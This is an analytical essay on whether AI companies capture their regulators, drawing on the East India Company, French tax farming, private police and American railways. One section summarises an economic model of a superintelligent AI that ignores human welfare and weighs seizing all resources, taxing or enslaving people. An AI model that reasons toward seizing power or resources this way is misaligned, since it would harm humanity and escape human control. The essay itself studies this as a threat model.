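The evidence from Europe is closer to Carpenter's standard. In 2023 *Time* magazine published a paper in which OpenAI had urged EU officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, and legislators later left out the wording OpenAI objected to. However, Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, and the final AI Act put separate duties on general-purpose models. Proving capture would require showing that this arrangement left the public worse off and that the lobbying helped to cause it.

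Some recent calls for federal action have come from employees rather than companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories of a July statement, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. A slowdown could help the leading companies by preserving their lead, or it could hurt them more than anyone else. The effect would depend on whether the limits applied first to the most advanced models or to the companies trying to catch up, which would be clear from any draft law.

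Whether federal preemption of state AI laws is a sign of capture depends mostly on what would replace them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state AI rules. That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such rules from a budget bill. Anthropic had opposed the ban, so the industry was not united. A single national standard about as strict as the laws it overrode could serve the public well, because companies would no longer have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Preemption with no replacement would be much easier to describe as a move towards the industry's interests. A company's response to a strict federal bill that also overrode state laws would make its motives clearer. If it supported preemption only when the federal rules were weak, its argument for uniformity would be hard to believe.

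Anthropic's September 2025 endorsement of California's SB 53 raises a different suspicion. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. But the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, not on start-ups. The burden could still be uneven among large companies. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be about 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.01 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Sacks's charge would be stronger if Anthropic had asked legislators to lower the threshold, or if companies near it had stopped developing advanced models because of the law.

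Nobody outside the government can properly test the Trump administration's new framework for the most advanced AI models for signs of capture. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public didn't know the thresholds, the models covered or the "trusted partners" that would get early access to them. Only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework, according to Fortune's source, and smaller laboratories were worried. Secrecy may be justified where the tests concern cyberweapons, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing the rules with the public interest, which is Carpenter's first step in identifying capture. Publishing a list of who attended and what changes they requested would reveal a good deal without disclosing how the tests work.

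### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump met technology executives at the White House and published an agreement with them. It is known both as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Trump said he had signed it too.

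Duball describes a four-point plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend), and to give the responsible staff enough authority to act. They also accepted outside assessments and an independent board-level committee to review reports on their controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes a promise to ensure that AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clear response to incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

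The White House did not announce any way of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, described the framework as a positive step in many ways but said it left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

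An allegation of capture could start from the claim that the public interest required enforceable rules. Many Americans seem dissatisfied with what companies do on their own. In a September poll reported by The Straits Times, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It would be harder to show that the accord moved policy away from the public interest, because Trump already opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. The accord moved policy slightly towards the public interest if the alternative was no action, but away from it if the accord relieved pressure for a law that would otherwise have passed. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that an earlier congressional report on AI was out of date and consensus "elusive", which suggests that no such law was close.

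OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended the meeting. He and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2025. This is evidence of access and perhaps of motive, but it does not establish who wrote the accord or what the White House gave up. Successive drafts would be much better evidence of intent, especially if they showed officials removing an enforcement clause at the companies' request.

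Later conduct will also help to show whether the 2026 accord is a first step towards regulation or a substitute for it. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023, and nine more joined later. Three months after the first commitments, he ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on their public conduct in 2025, and the average was only a little over half of the available marks. Mark Zuckerberg called the 2026 accord "a start". The case for capture becomes weaker if binding rules follow or an unfavourable audit delays a profitable model, and stronger if companies cite the accord to Congress or the courts as a reason not to regulate them.

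### How industry's evidence reaches officials

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, was an early attempt to identify the industry's channels of influence. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which outcomes would amount to capture and how companies might bring them about. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

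| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems get attention | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts show what experts had noticed or feared, not how often each channel changed a policy. The interviews also took place before Trump returned to office and the industry developed closer ties with the White House.

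One of these channels, the information that officials receive, leaves a public record. Before making a rule, American agencies usually have to invite written comments and consider them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that companies can gain control of a decision by submitting more technical material than anyone else can, which she calls *information capture*. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They collected 13,698 comments, then removed duplicates from mass campaigns and documents shorter than two pages, leaving 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

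Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations. The estimates imply that a business comment of typical length cites about four sources, while a comment of that length from a university or civil society group cites more than nine. University comments cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments did, and business comments relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources over three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

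Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other organisations in how much they cited their own work, though they had also expected businesses to do so more, as the food industry had in an earlier study. About 55 percent of all self-citations came from 38 organisations of several types, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. Of businesses' citations to their own research papers, 64 percent were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities.

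Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is a reasonable reading, but the number of citations is a poor measure of an information advantage. The information a regulator most needs from an AI company, such as the results of internal tests, is often unpublished, and a company can describe it without citing anything. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put technical material, and could not measure whether the comments changed any rules. They cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss a comment to protect a rule from legal challenge, so a long reply to a company is weak evidence of the company's influence.

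Companies can also influence regulation through the tools they build. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that technologies presented as protecting the public may help companies avoid oversight. Federated learning, for example, trains a model on data that stay on users' devices. This can protect privacy, but it may also put the training outside laws written for companies that collect data. Yew and Judge also argue that safety evaluations and alignment techniques can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

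The White House accord could have this effect, because its auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A system that did exactly what its designers wanted could pass such an audit and still harm the public. However, Yew and Judge identify a possible use of safety research, and this does not prove that a particular company intended it. Evaluations can also be a regulator's only way to learn what a model can do. A company offering its own tests as a reason to be exempt from outside ones would be a better sign of capture.

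### Private overseers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture. Ball proposes that the government instead authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. The bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods of checking compliance, and the government could withdraw authorisation from any body that ignored violations.

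Competition among overseers could make capture harder, because a company that influenced one would not control the others. But it could also make capture easier if developers chose the most lenient overseer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

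An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a partial remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as just below the limit. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that emissions were within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Private oversight can work much better when the company does not choose or pay its overseer, though AI auditors would have to judge things far less clearly defined than the amount of dust a factory emits.

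The liability protection makes a captured overseer more harmful. If an ordinary regulator is captured, people hurt by a company's product can often still sue. Under Ball's scheme, a lenient certificate would also block some of those lawsuits. Capture could then be strong, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, even if the private body did some useful work.

The government would also need experts who could tell a careful overseer from a lenient one, so it would still face the shortage of expertise that makes a public regulator vulnerable to capture. Supervising a few private bodies might take fewer people than inspecting every developer. But Ball observes that because there are few leading developers, they are relatively easy to observe through the law without a large increase in state capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with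 roughly five leading laboratories, government assessments could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that rules written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies that already dominate it, partly because agencies without enough expertise turn to those companies for guidance. He prefers general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts, which judges can apply to any product. No AI company can easily rewrite the whole law of negligence, but courts usually act after someone has suffered harm. The risk of capture justifies doing without specific rules only if the captured rules would be worse than none. Dickinson's argument is therefore much stronger against a licensing system that shuts out competitors than against a duty to report accidents.

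### Regulators that use AI and regulators it overwhelms

A company might influence the decisions of an agency that runs on its models without contacting any officials. For example, an agency might use a developer's model to summarise thousands of comments on a rule for AI developers. If the model tended to present the industry's objections slightly more clearly than others, it could affect what officials read, perhaps without anyone noticing. This would be an unusually effective form of capture if the developer had trained the model to do it. An accidental tendency could harm the public just as much, but it would not meet Carpenter's third step, which requires intent. A standard of proof designed for lobbyists may therefore miss some influence from automation.

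Agencies can at least test for such a bias. Tran and colleagues used Google's and Anthropic's models to process comments on AI regulation, some of which came from AI companies. They compared the extracted citations with a human-labelled set. They also checked by hand how Anthropic's model had classified 623 sources, and found only three errors. An agency could check its summaries similarly, or give the same comments to models from competing companies. The second method would not reveal a bias that all the companies shared, such as one towards light regulation.

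Even if an agency reads every comment itself, its officials may hesitate to impose a heavy fine on a company they depend on to run their case system. This dependence gives the company structural power, which becomes capture only if the company deliberately uses it to weaken a rule. It would be useful to compare the penalties an agency imposes on its suppliers with those it imposes on other companies for similar violations.

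An agency too stretched to check what companies report is vulnerable in a different way. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company has to buy the agency's silence because the agency may discover the truth. If the agency has no time to investigate, the company can keep its secret without paying. The Institute for Security and Technology identifies this weakness in a proposed framework under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test advanced models before release. The center could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests were not finished by a deadline. If the center could complete 12 reviews a year, eight models would reach the public without a full review in a year with 20 releases, and 28 would in a year with 40.

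Companies might cause such a backlog by working faster, which would not be capture. They might also add to it deliberately, by submitting thousands of pages of AI-written documents just before the deadline or by lobbying Congress to keep the center small. If a company promised to cooperate with the reviews but opposed funding them, that would be good evidence of intent.

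## When firms did the state's work: trading companies, tax farmers and private police

In the 1760s the British Parliament knew very little about what the East India Company was doing. The Company, a trading firm with shareholders in London, had begun to collect taxes in Bengal, and letters from there took about six months to arrive. It had partly replaced the Mughal Empire while still depending on the British state. Its history tests the prediction that firms want more from politics once they do a state's work, and shows what a government has to learn before it can take that work back.

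### The East India Company, 1600 to 1858

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it the sole English right to trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The merchants wanted a monopoly because voyages took years and often failed, and they did not want rivals to profit from trade routes they had paid to open. Governments charged for the privilege, usually by asking for loans. In 1698 competing merchants lent the government £2 million and got a charter for their own company, which later merged with the original.

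In 1661 Charles II let the East India Company make war on non-Christian rulers. The Company wanted this power to defend its trading posts, and the Crown gained a presence in Asia that the Company paid for. In the 1740s the Company began to build a large army, mostly of Indian soldiers, to fight its French rival. It still needed the state's help in a crisis. A royal regiment and a naval squadron supported Robert Clive's campaign against the ruler of Bengal, whom he defeated at Plassey in 1757.

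That victory and another at Buxar in 1764 gave the Company control of the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, as UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains. The Mughal emperor formally granted it the right to collect taxes in 1765, and Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the British government £400,000 a year to leave this income alone.

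Drought ruined the harvest in 1769, and the famine that followed killed between one and ten million people. The Company spent little on relief and kept collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported that net revenue had been higher in 1771 than in 1768. One reason was that collectors made survivors pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

Seven years after it began taxing Bengal, the East India Company ran out of money in London and needed the British state to rescue it. Its employees had been sending their fortunes home by paying cash into its treasury in Bengal in return for bills that its London office had to honour. *The East India Company crisis of 1772* (Bowen, 2009) describes the alarm when people realised that these bills had far exceeded the agreed limits. The Company had also just paid its shareholders a dividend of 12.5 percent, according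 to World History Encyclopedia. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and refunded the British duty on tea that it shipped to America, a concession that provoked the Boston Tea Party.

The East India Company also had supporters in Parliament. Some employees who came home rich, known as nabobs, bought seats in the House of Commons. UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion* describes fears that they would form an unbeatable bloc there. About 45 of them sat in the Commons between 1784 and 1790, some 8 percent of members, but they never acted together. Members with large investments in the Company may have mattered more. According to Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act*, they influenced the prime minister, Lord North, who agreed with the Company's critics but settled for a compromise in 1773.

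Ten years later a new government proposed to hand the Company's powers to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company campaigned hard against the bill, and the House of Lords rejected it after George III let it be known that he would treat the bill's supporters as enemies. The king then dismissed the government. The Company backed the next prime minister, William Pitt, whose India Act of 1784 let the Company keep most of its power to appoint officials. The king's opposition was probably the deciding factor, but the Company had helped to bring down a government that threatened it.

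### How Britain took control

The loan of 1773 gave the government the bargaining power to set conditions. The Company had to recognise the state's ultimate authority over its territories and accept a governor-general with a council of four. It also had to regularly show ministers its letters from India about revenue, war and administration. The 1784 Act created a Board of Control, whose six members could direct the Company's policy.

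Parliament opened trade with India to other British firms in 1813, after merchants and manufacturers from across the country had lobbied against the East India Company's monopoly. In 1833 it ended the Company's remaining trade, leaving it only the work of government. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Government of India Act transferred the Company's territories, officials and army to the Crown, despite a petition that the philosopher John Stuart Mill, a senior employee, had drafted in the Company's defence.

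By then the government had supervised the Company for more than 70 years. The Company's future administrators had trained at a special college since 1806, and from 1855 they had to pass a competitive examination. Britain therefore took over a working organisation that it already knew how to direct. North had told Parliament in 1773 that the Crown would run the territories better, but the Crown then lacked both the staff and the information to try.

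### When a ruler has reason to govern well

Olson's settled bandit limits what he takes because he profits from his subjects' work. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, developed this idea into a model of how heavily different rulers tax. For illustration, suppose that a country produces 100 without taxes and 100(1 − t) at tax rate t. A ruler who also owns a share F of what is left after tax receives

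R = 100(1 − t)[t + F(1 − t)]

The t inside the brackets stands for tax revenue, and F(1 − t) for the ruler's own earnings. For F up to one half, the rate that gives the ruler the most is

t* = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F))

| Ruler's share of after-tax output | Tax rate | Output | Ruler's income | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A quarter | 33% | 67 | 33 | 33 |
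| Half | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A ruler with earnings of his own taxes less because high taxes shrink those earnings too. If he earns half of society's income, he stops taxing for his own benefit. McGuire and Olson call an interest this large "super-encompassing". They show that, by the same logic, a democratic majority whose members earn market incomes always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would take.

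Rulers also pay for public goods in this model, but too few of them. If a ruler takes half of all output, he gains from a road that costs him 10 only if it raises output by more than 20, while the country as a whole gains if it raises output by more than 10.

All this assumes the ruler expects to stay. Olson pointed out that an autocrat who expects a brief tenure does better to confiscate. Suppose a ruler can either seize 100 this year and then collect only 10 a year, because people stop investing, or collect a steady 40 a year. Over three years he gets 120 either way. If he expects to leave sooner, he gets more by confiscating.

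### Short horizons in Bengal

The Company existed for 274 years, but the people who made its decisions did not plan to stay in Bengal, so they had little reason to govern with the distant future in mind. Clive's last term as governor there lasted less than two years, and most employees hoped to make a fortune and go home before disease killed them. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the day after an official left with his money, an earthquake could swallow the whole country without affecting his interests.

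The shareholders had little more reason to care. They could sell at any time, and Smith thought many bought stock mainly for a vote on who got the lucrative jobs in India. In the 1773 Act, Parliament tried to make directors and shareholders take a longer view by giving directors four-year terms and requiring shareholders to hold their stock for a year before they could vote.

Smith also saw a conflict that the model leaves out. In a passage reproduced by The Victorian Web, he wrote that the Company, as a sovereign, should want Indian goods to sell for as much as possible, since its subjects would then prosper, but as a merchant it wanted to buy those goods cheaply. A ruler who profits by underpaying his subjects may harm them even if he plans to stay for a long time. *Adam Smith on the wretched spirit of monopoly* argues that this combination of economic and political power was the real target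 of Smith's attack on the Company.

The famine fits the prediction about short horizons. The Company kept its revenue up for a year or two but harmed the farmers and labourers who produced it, and History Hit's *What Brought Down the East India Company?* links its later financial trouble to that harm. But a single case cannot prove the model. The Company did not cause the drought, and its directors were too far away to respond quickly even if they had wanted to.

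Later reforms give less support to the idea that rulers with longer time horizons govern better. Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786, raised officials' salaries and restricted their private trade. In 1793 he fixed Bengal's land tax permanently, so that landlords would keep the gains from any improvements they made. But the tax was high, many landlords lost their estates when they could not pay it, and their tenants got little protection.

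### France's tax farmers

French kings sold the right to collect some of their taxes, a practice called *tax farming*. From the 1680s a syndicate of financiers known as the General Farm collected the duties on salt, tobacco, drink and goods crossing internal borders, under leases that usually lasted six years. It paid the Crown a fixed sum and kept whatever it collected above that. By the late eighteenth century it employed about 30,000 people, most of them armed guards, and supplied at least a third of royal revenue.

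The farmers also lent to the Crown. Investors distrusted a king who had often failed to pay his debts, but they would lend to financiers who held the tax receipts. This credit, more than their skill at collecting taxes, made the farmers hard to dismiss. They wanted cheap leases from the Crown, and they gave courtiers hidden shares of the profits. They also needed the state's help against smugglers, and in the 1780s they got permission to build a wall around Paris to keep out untaxed goods.

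Jacques Necker, who ran the royal finances, moved some of these taxes to paid administrators in 1780. The revolutionary government abolished the General Farm in 1791, before it had a working replacement. Revenue collapsed, and the government paid its bills by printing money. In 1794 it executed 28 of the tax farmers, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. Napoleon brought back taxes on drink in 1804, with state collectors.

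England had replaced its tax farmers more successfully a century earlier. The government took over the collection of customs in 1671 and of the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, in 1683. Officials kept many of the farmers' experienced collectors, put them on salaries and trained them in standard methods of measurement and bookkeeping. After 1688, Parliament's backing for the public debt also gave the government a cheaper source of credit. In 1791 France lacked both the trained staff and the alternative lender it needed to do without its tax farmers.

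### Private police in the United States

In the nineteenth century, American states had few police outside the cities, so companies hired their own. Pennsylvania gave police powers to railway guards in 1865 and to the guards of coal and iron companies a year later. The companies paid the guards, but the guards' authority to arrest trespassers and strikers came from the state. Other employers hired the Pinkerton National Detective Agency, which also worked for the federal Justice Department.

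In July 1892, during a labour dispute, Carnegie Steel sent about 300 Pinkerton agents by barge to take control of its mill at Homestead, Pennsylvania. About ten people died in the fighting, and the agents surrendered to the workers. The company recovered the mill only after the governor sent some 8,500 state militiamen.

Congress responded with the Anti-Pinkerton Act of 1893, which forbids the federal government to employ people from the Pinkerton agency or similar organisations. Private companies could still hire them. In 1977 an appeals court ruled that the Act covers only organisations that offer armed, quasi-military forces for hire, so it does not stop federal agencies from using ordinary security guards.

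The ban took effect long before the government had a substitute. The Justice Department borrowed detectives from the Secret Service until 1908, when Congress stopped this and the department set up the bureau that became the FBI. Pennsylvania founded a state police force in 1905, after a long coal strike, but did not abolish company police until the 1930s. Public control did not make policing neutral, since the state police also broke strikes.

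### A superintelligent ruler

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies the McGuire–Olson model, which does not require a human ruler, to an AI system far more capable than people. He assumes that the system gives no weight to human welfare, seeks resources and obtains them in whatever way uses up the fewest. He then removes humanity's protections from the model one at a time.

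If governments can punish theft, and doing so costs them less than the theft itself, the AI trades for what it wants. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival, so it takes less in order to keep them. If it has no rivals, it must choose between seizing everything and leaving people enough to go on producing. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything once, s what it gets in each later period, and T what it could get by taxing in every period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. It prefers to tax if

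δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With the earlier figures of 100, 10 and 40, δ must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital system to be more patient than this because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving a powerful AI short-term goals to make it safer could make it more predatory. He also suggests that a patient AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule to encourage investment, much as Cornwallis did in Bengal.

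Thompson argues that even an AI with only one opportunity to steal might pay for goods in advance, because people could refuse to produce more than they need to survive. This model draws on research into trade with bandits in west central Africa, and it works only if the AI cannot force people to produce. In his analysis, the worst outcome therefore requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape and that cares little about the future.

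The result depends heavily on T being larger than s, meaning that people are worth more to the AI as taxpayers than their land and minerals are without them. If the AI's own machines could use the seized resources to produce 60 a year, seizing everything would be the better choice at any value of δ, and a patient AI would gain the most from it. Thompson replies that the AI would still leave some tasks to people because its own computing power would have better uses. This shows that human work would be worth something, but not that it would be worth more than the food, land and energy people need. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

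Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, and expects a patient owner to provide food and health care. But many Caribbean sugar planters worked enslaved people to death because they could buy replacements. For an AI that needs nothing from humans, he suggests paying it to limit the harm it causes, but people would have to offer something it still wanted. His argument weakens the claim that a powerful and hostile AI would certainly destroy humanity, but it offers little reassurance about an AI that can replace human work cheaply.

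### How AI firms differ from the East India Company

Singh and Reuel cite the Company as an early example of a private body with the powers of a state. AI firms, however, have no army and govern no territory. Some technology investors would like them to govern territory. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays by scholars of international politics, describes plans for *charter cities*, which would have their own laws and administration, and *network states*, online communities that would acquire land and seek diplomatic recognition.

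These plans have made little progress without a government's help. In 2021 Nevada's governor proposed letting technology companies form local governments, with their own taxes and courts, if they bought 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. He soon backed down after a public outcry. The founder of Praxis, a network-state project, went to Greenland to try to buy it but learned that it was not for sale. SpaceX got its own town, Starbase, in May 2025, but as a municipality under Texas law. Atal and colleagues note that colonial companies had armies to hold their territory, whereas today's entrepreneurs rely on the state to turn their property into territory.

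AI firms are also within easy reach of their home governments. Singh and Reuel list antitrust law and export controls among the tools a state can use against them. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* notes that governments can break up technology companies, and that no technology company has broken up a government. Eighteenth-century ministers also had legal authority over the Company, but its soldiers and tax collectors were months away by sea.

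AI firms also lack the legal monopoly that the East India Company held. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because other firms sold similar models, but Parliament had no other company that could take over in Bengal.

An AI firm paid for particular services would probably lack an encompassing interest, and it may not last. Atal and colleagues report that none of the ten most valuable companies of 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, while eight of the ten largest economies of 1980 were still among the ten largest. Founders who control their firms through special voting shares can plan further ahead than a Company official on a short posting, but their wealth still depends on the firm rather than the country.

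The comparison is closer for countries that buy their technology from abroad. Indonesia has moved its immigration service to Amazon's cloud, but its voters have no say over Amazon or the government that regulates it, just as Bengalis had no say over the Company or Parliament. Atal and colleagues also describe how American diplomats and Starlink executives together pressed the Gambia to license Starlink in 2025, while Elon Musk was helping to decide which foreign aid to cut. The Company had similarly used the Royal Navy to get what it could not obtain abroad through trade alone.

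## Railways, electricity and telephones: what earlier infrastructure industries wanted from the state

American railways, power companies and telephone companies each outgrew the officials who were supposed to oversee them, though none governed people as the East India Company did. A state legislature could not regulate a railway beyond the state line, and a city council could not judge the costs of a power station that served thirty towns. These industries therefore test the cost-of-governing scenario, in which a technology makes the state's work harder. The companies cared a great deal about which level of government regulated them, and their preferences changed as governments learned to regulate them.

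### Railways and public money

Under the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, the federal government gave railway companies alternate one-mile sections of land along their track, in a checkerboard pattern, and lent them money for 30 years at low interest. The land rose in value once trains ran past it, so the railways profited from the work that the public was subsidising. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) explains that they also sold their own bonds, secured on the same assets as the government's loans. In return for the land and loans, the government got special low rates for its own freight and passengers. It got nothing similar for the farmers who bought the land, many of whom came to depend on a single line. Sending freight a short distance to Chicago could cost them twice as much per unit of weight as sending it further on a route with competing railways.

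The leading shareholders of the Union Pacific Railroad also owned Crédit Mobilier, the company that built its track. They could therefore overcharge the railway and keep the difference, which came to $19 million according to *Crédit Mobilier of America scandal (1872)* (Webb, 2023). One of them, Oakes Ames, was a member of Congress. He offered colleagues Crédit Mobilier shares at about half their market value and lent them the money to buy. Fifteen House members benefited, including several committee chairs (*Crédit Mobilier of America*). After the *New York Sun* published the story in 1872, the House censured Ames but expelled nobody.

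Access to politicians did not always get the railways what they wanted. In 1878 Congress considered a bill to make the Union Pacific and Central Pacific set money aside to repay their government loans. Collis Huntington of the Central Pacific lobbied senators himself and believed he was only two votes short, but notes published by Stanford University show an amendment to gut the bill lost by 35 votes to 23. The bill became law, and the government eventually recovered most of its money.

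### From state laws to a federal commission

In the 1870s the Grange, a farmers' movement, persuaded several Midwestern legislatures to cap railway rates, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld these laws. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* describes the state commissions as ineffective, incompetent and sometimes corrupt. *Escaping the Periphery* (Maggor, 2024) disagrees, arguing that rate regulation had far more influence on how railways built and ran their lines than historians assume, and that it helped the West develop factories rather than only ship out raw materials.

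Even a capable state commission had no authority beyond the state line. The Wabash railway charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer but had less competition between railways. Illinois law prohibited charging more for the shorter journey. In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Wabash* case that a state could not regulate journeys that crossed its borders. No federal agency existed to regulate them.

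Congress filled the gap in February 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Act, which required "reasonable and just" rates and banned secret discounts to favoured customers. It also barred railways from charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line, and from forming *pools*, agreements to share traffic or revenue so that no railway had a reason to cut its prices. The Act created a five-member Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce these rules.

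For almost twenty years the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) could do little. Railways challenged its orders in court and won fifteen of sixteen rate cases in the Supreme Court, according to University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. In 1897 the Court ruled that the ICC had no power to set rates, and it also weakened the rule on short trips. Congress did not let the ICC set maximum rates until the Hepburn Act of 1906. In 1910 Congress also let it suspend a rate increase before the increase took effect.

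### Did the railways want regulation?

In 1965 the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that railways were the most important single advocates of federal regulation between 1877 and 1916, because they could not keep prices stable by themselves. Historians had previously agreed that farmers and other customers forced regulation on the railways. Harbeson (1967), in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, notes that Kolko conceded that railways did not start the movement for regulation and that no bill could have passed without support from their customers. But Kolko thought those customers were so divided that the railways could always find some who would back the law they preferred.

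There is direct evidence that railway managers wanted federal help. Their pools, which were agreements to keep prices up, kept collapsing because any member could secretly cut its prices and no court would enforce the agreement. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* recounts that Albert Fink, who ran the largest pool, asked the Senate in 1879 for legal pools under a federal railway commission. The same year, a government statistician reported that managers generally favoured an officially approved confederation of railways. In 1903 the Pennsylvania Railroad helped draft a law with tougher penalties for the secret discounts that large customers had been extracting from the railways.

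But the 1887 Act banned the pools that Fink had wanted Congress to enforce. The votes in Congress also fit Kolko's account poorly. In July 1886 the House chose between a strict bill by John Reagan of Texas and a milder Senate bill. Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, report that Reagan's bill won by 134 to 104. Members from the former Confederacy backed it by 57 to 4, so the rest of the House opposed it by 100 to 77. A member's general voting record, on matters such as the gold standard, predicted his vote better than measures of the railway interests in his district. Southern suspicion of large northern corporations seems to have influenced the vote more than anything the railways did.

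Investors' reactions suggest that both sides gained. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, studied monthly share prices from 1884 to 1888 for five groups of railways and one group of coal companies, which shipped much of their output over short distances. They compared these shares with the market around the *Wabash* ruling, which they treat as news that federal regulation was coming, and around the ICC's first strict reading of the rule on short trips. Over the two events combined, coal shares outperformed the market by 15.8 percent and the railway groups by between 2.3 and 13.1 percent.

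Coal companies gained because the law would lower their rates. The railways' gain is more surprising, but the rule on short trips can explain it. Suppose a railway carries 100 tons locally, where it has no competitors, and 100 tons on a long route where it has several. Cutting the long-distance rate by $1 a ton costs it $100 on the traffic it already has, so the cut pays if it wins more than $100 of new business. But if the two rates are equal and the law keeps the local rate from exceeding the long-distance rate, the railway must cut both, which costs it $200. Every railway therefore has less reason to start a price war, even without a pool.

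Gilligan and colleagues also tested Kolko's explanation. If the Act had helped railways by stabilising their pools, those with the least stable pools should have gained the most, but railways with profitable local monopolies gained more. One weakness of the study is that the *Wabash* ruling also freed railways from state laws, which could by itself have raised their share prices. This matters more if Poole and Rosenthal are right that Congress was going to pass some kind of railway bill anyway, since investors would then have learned less about federal law from the ruling.

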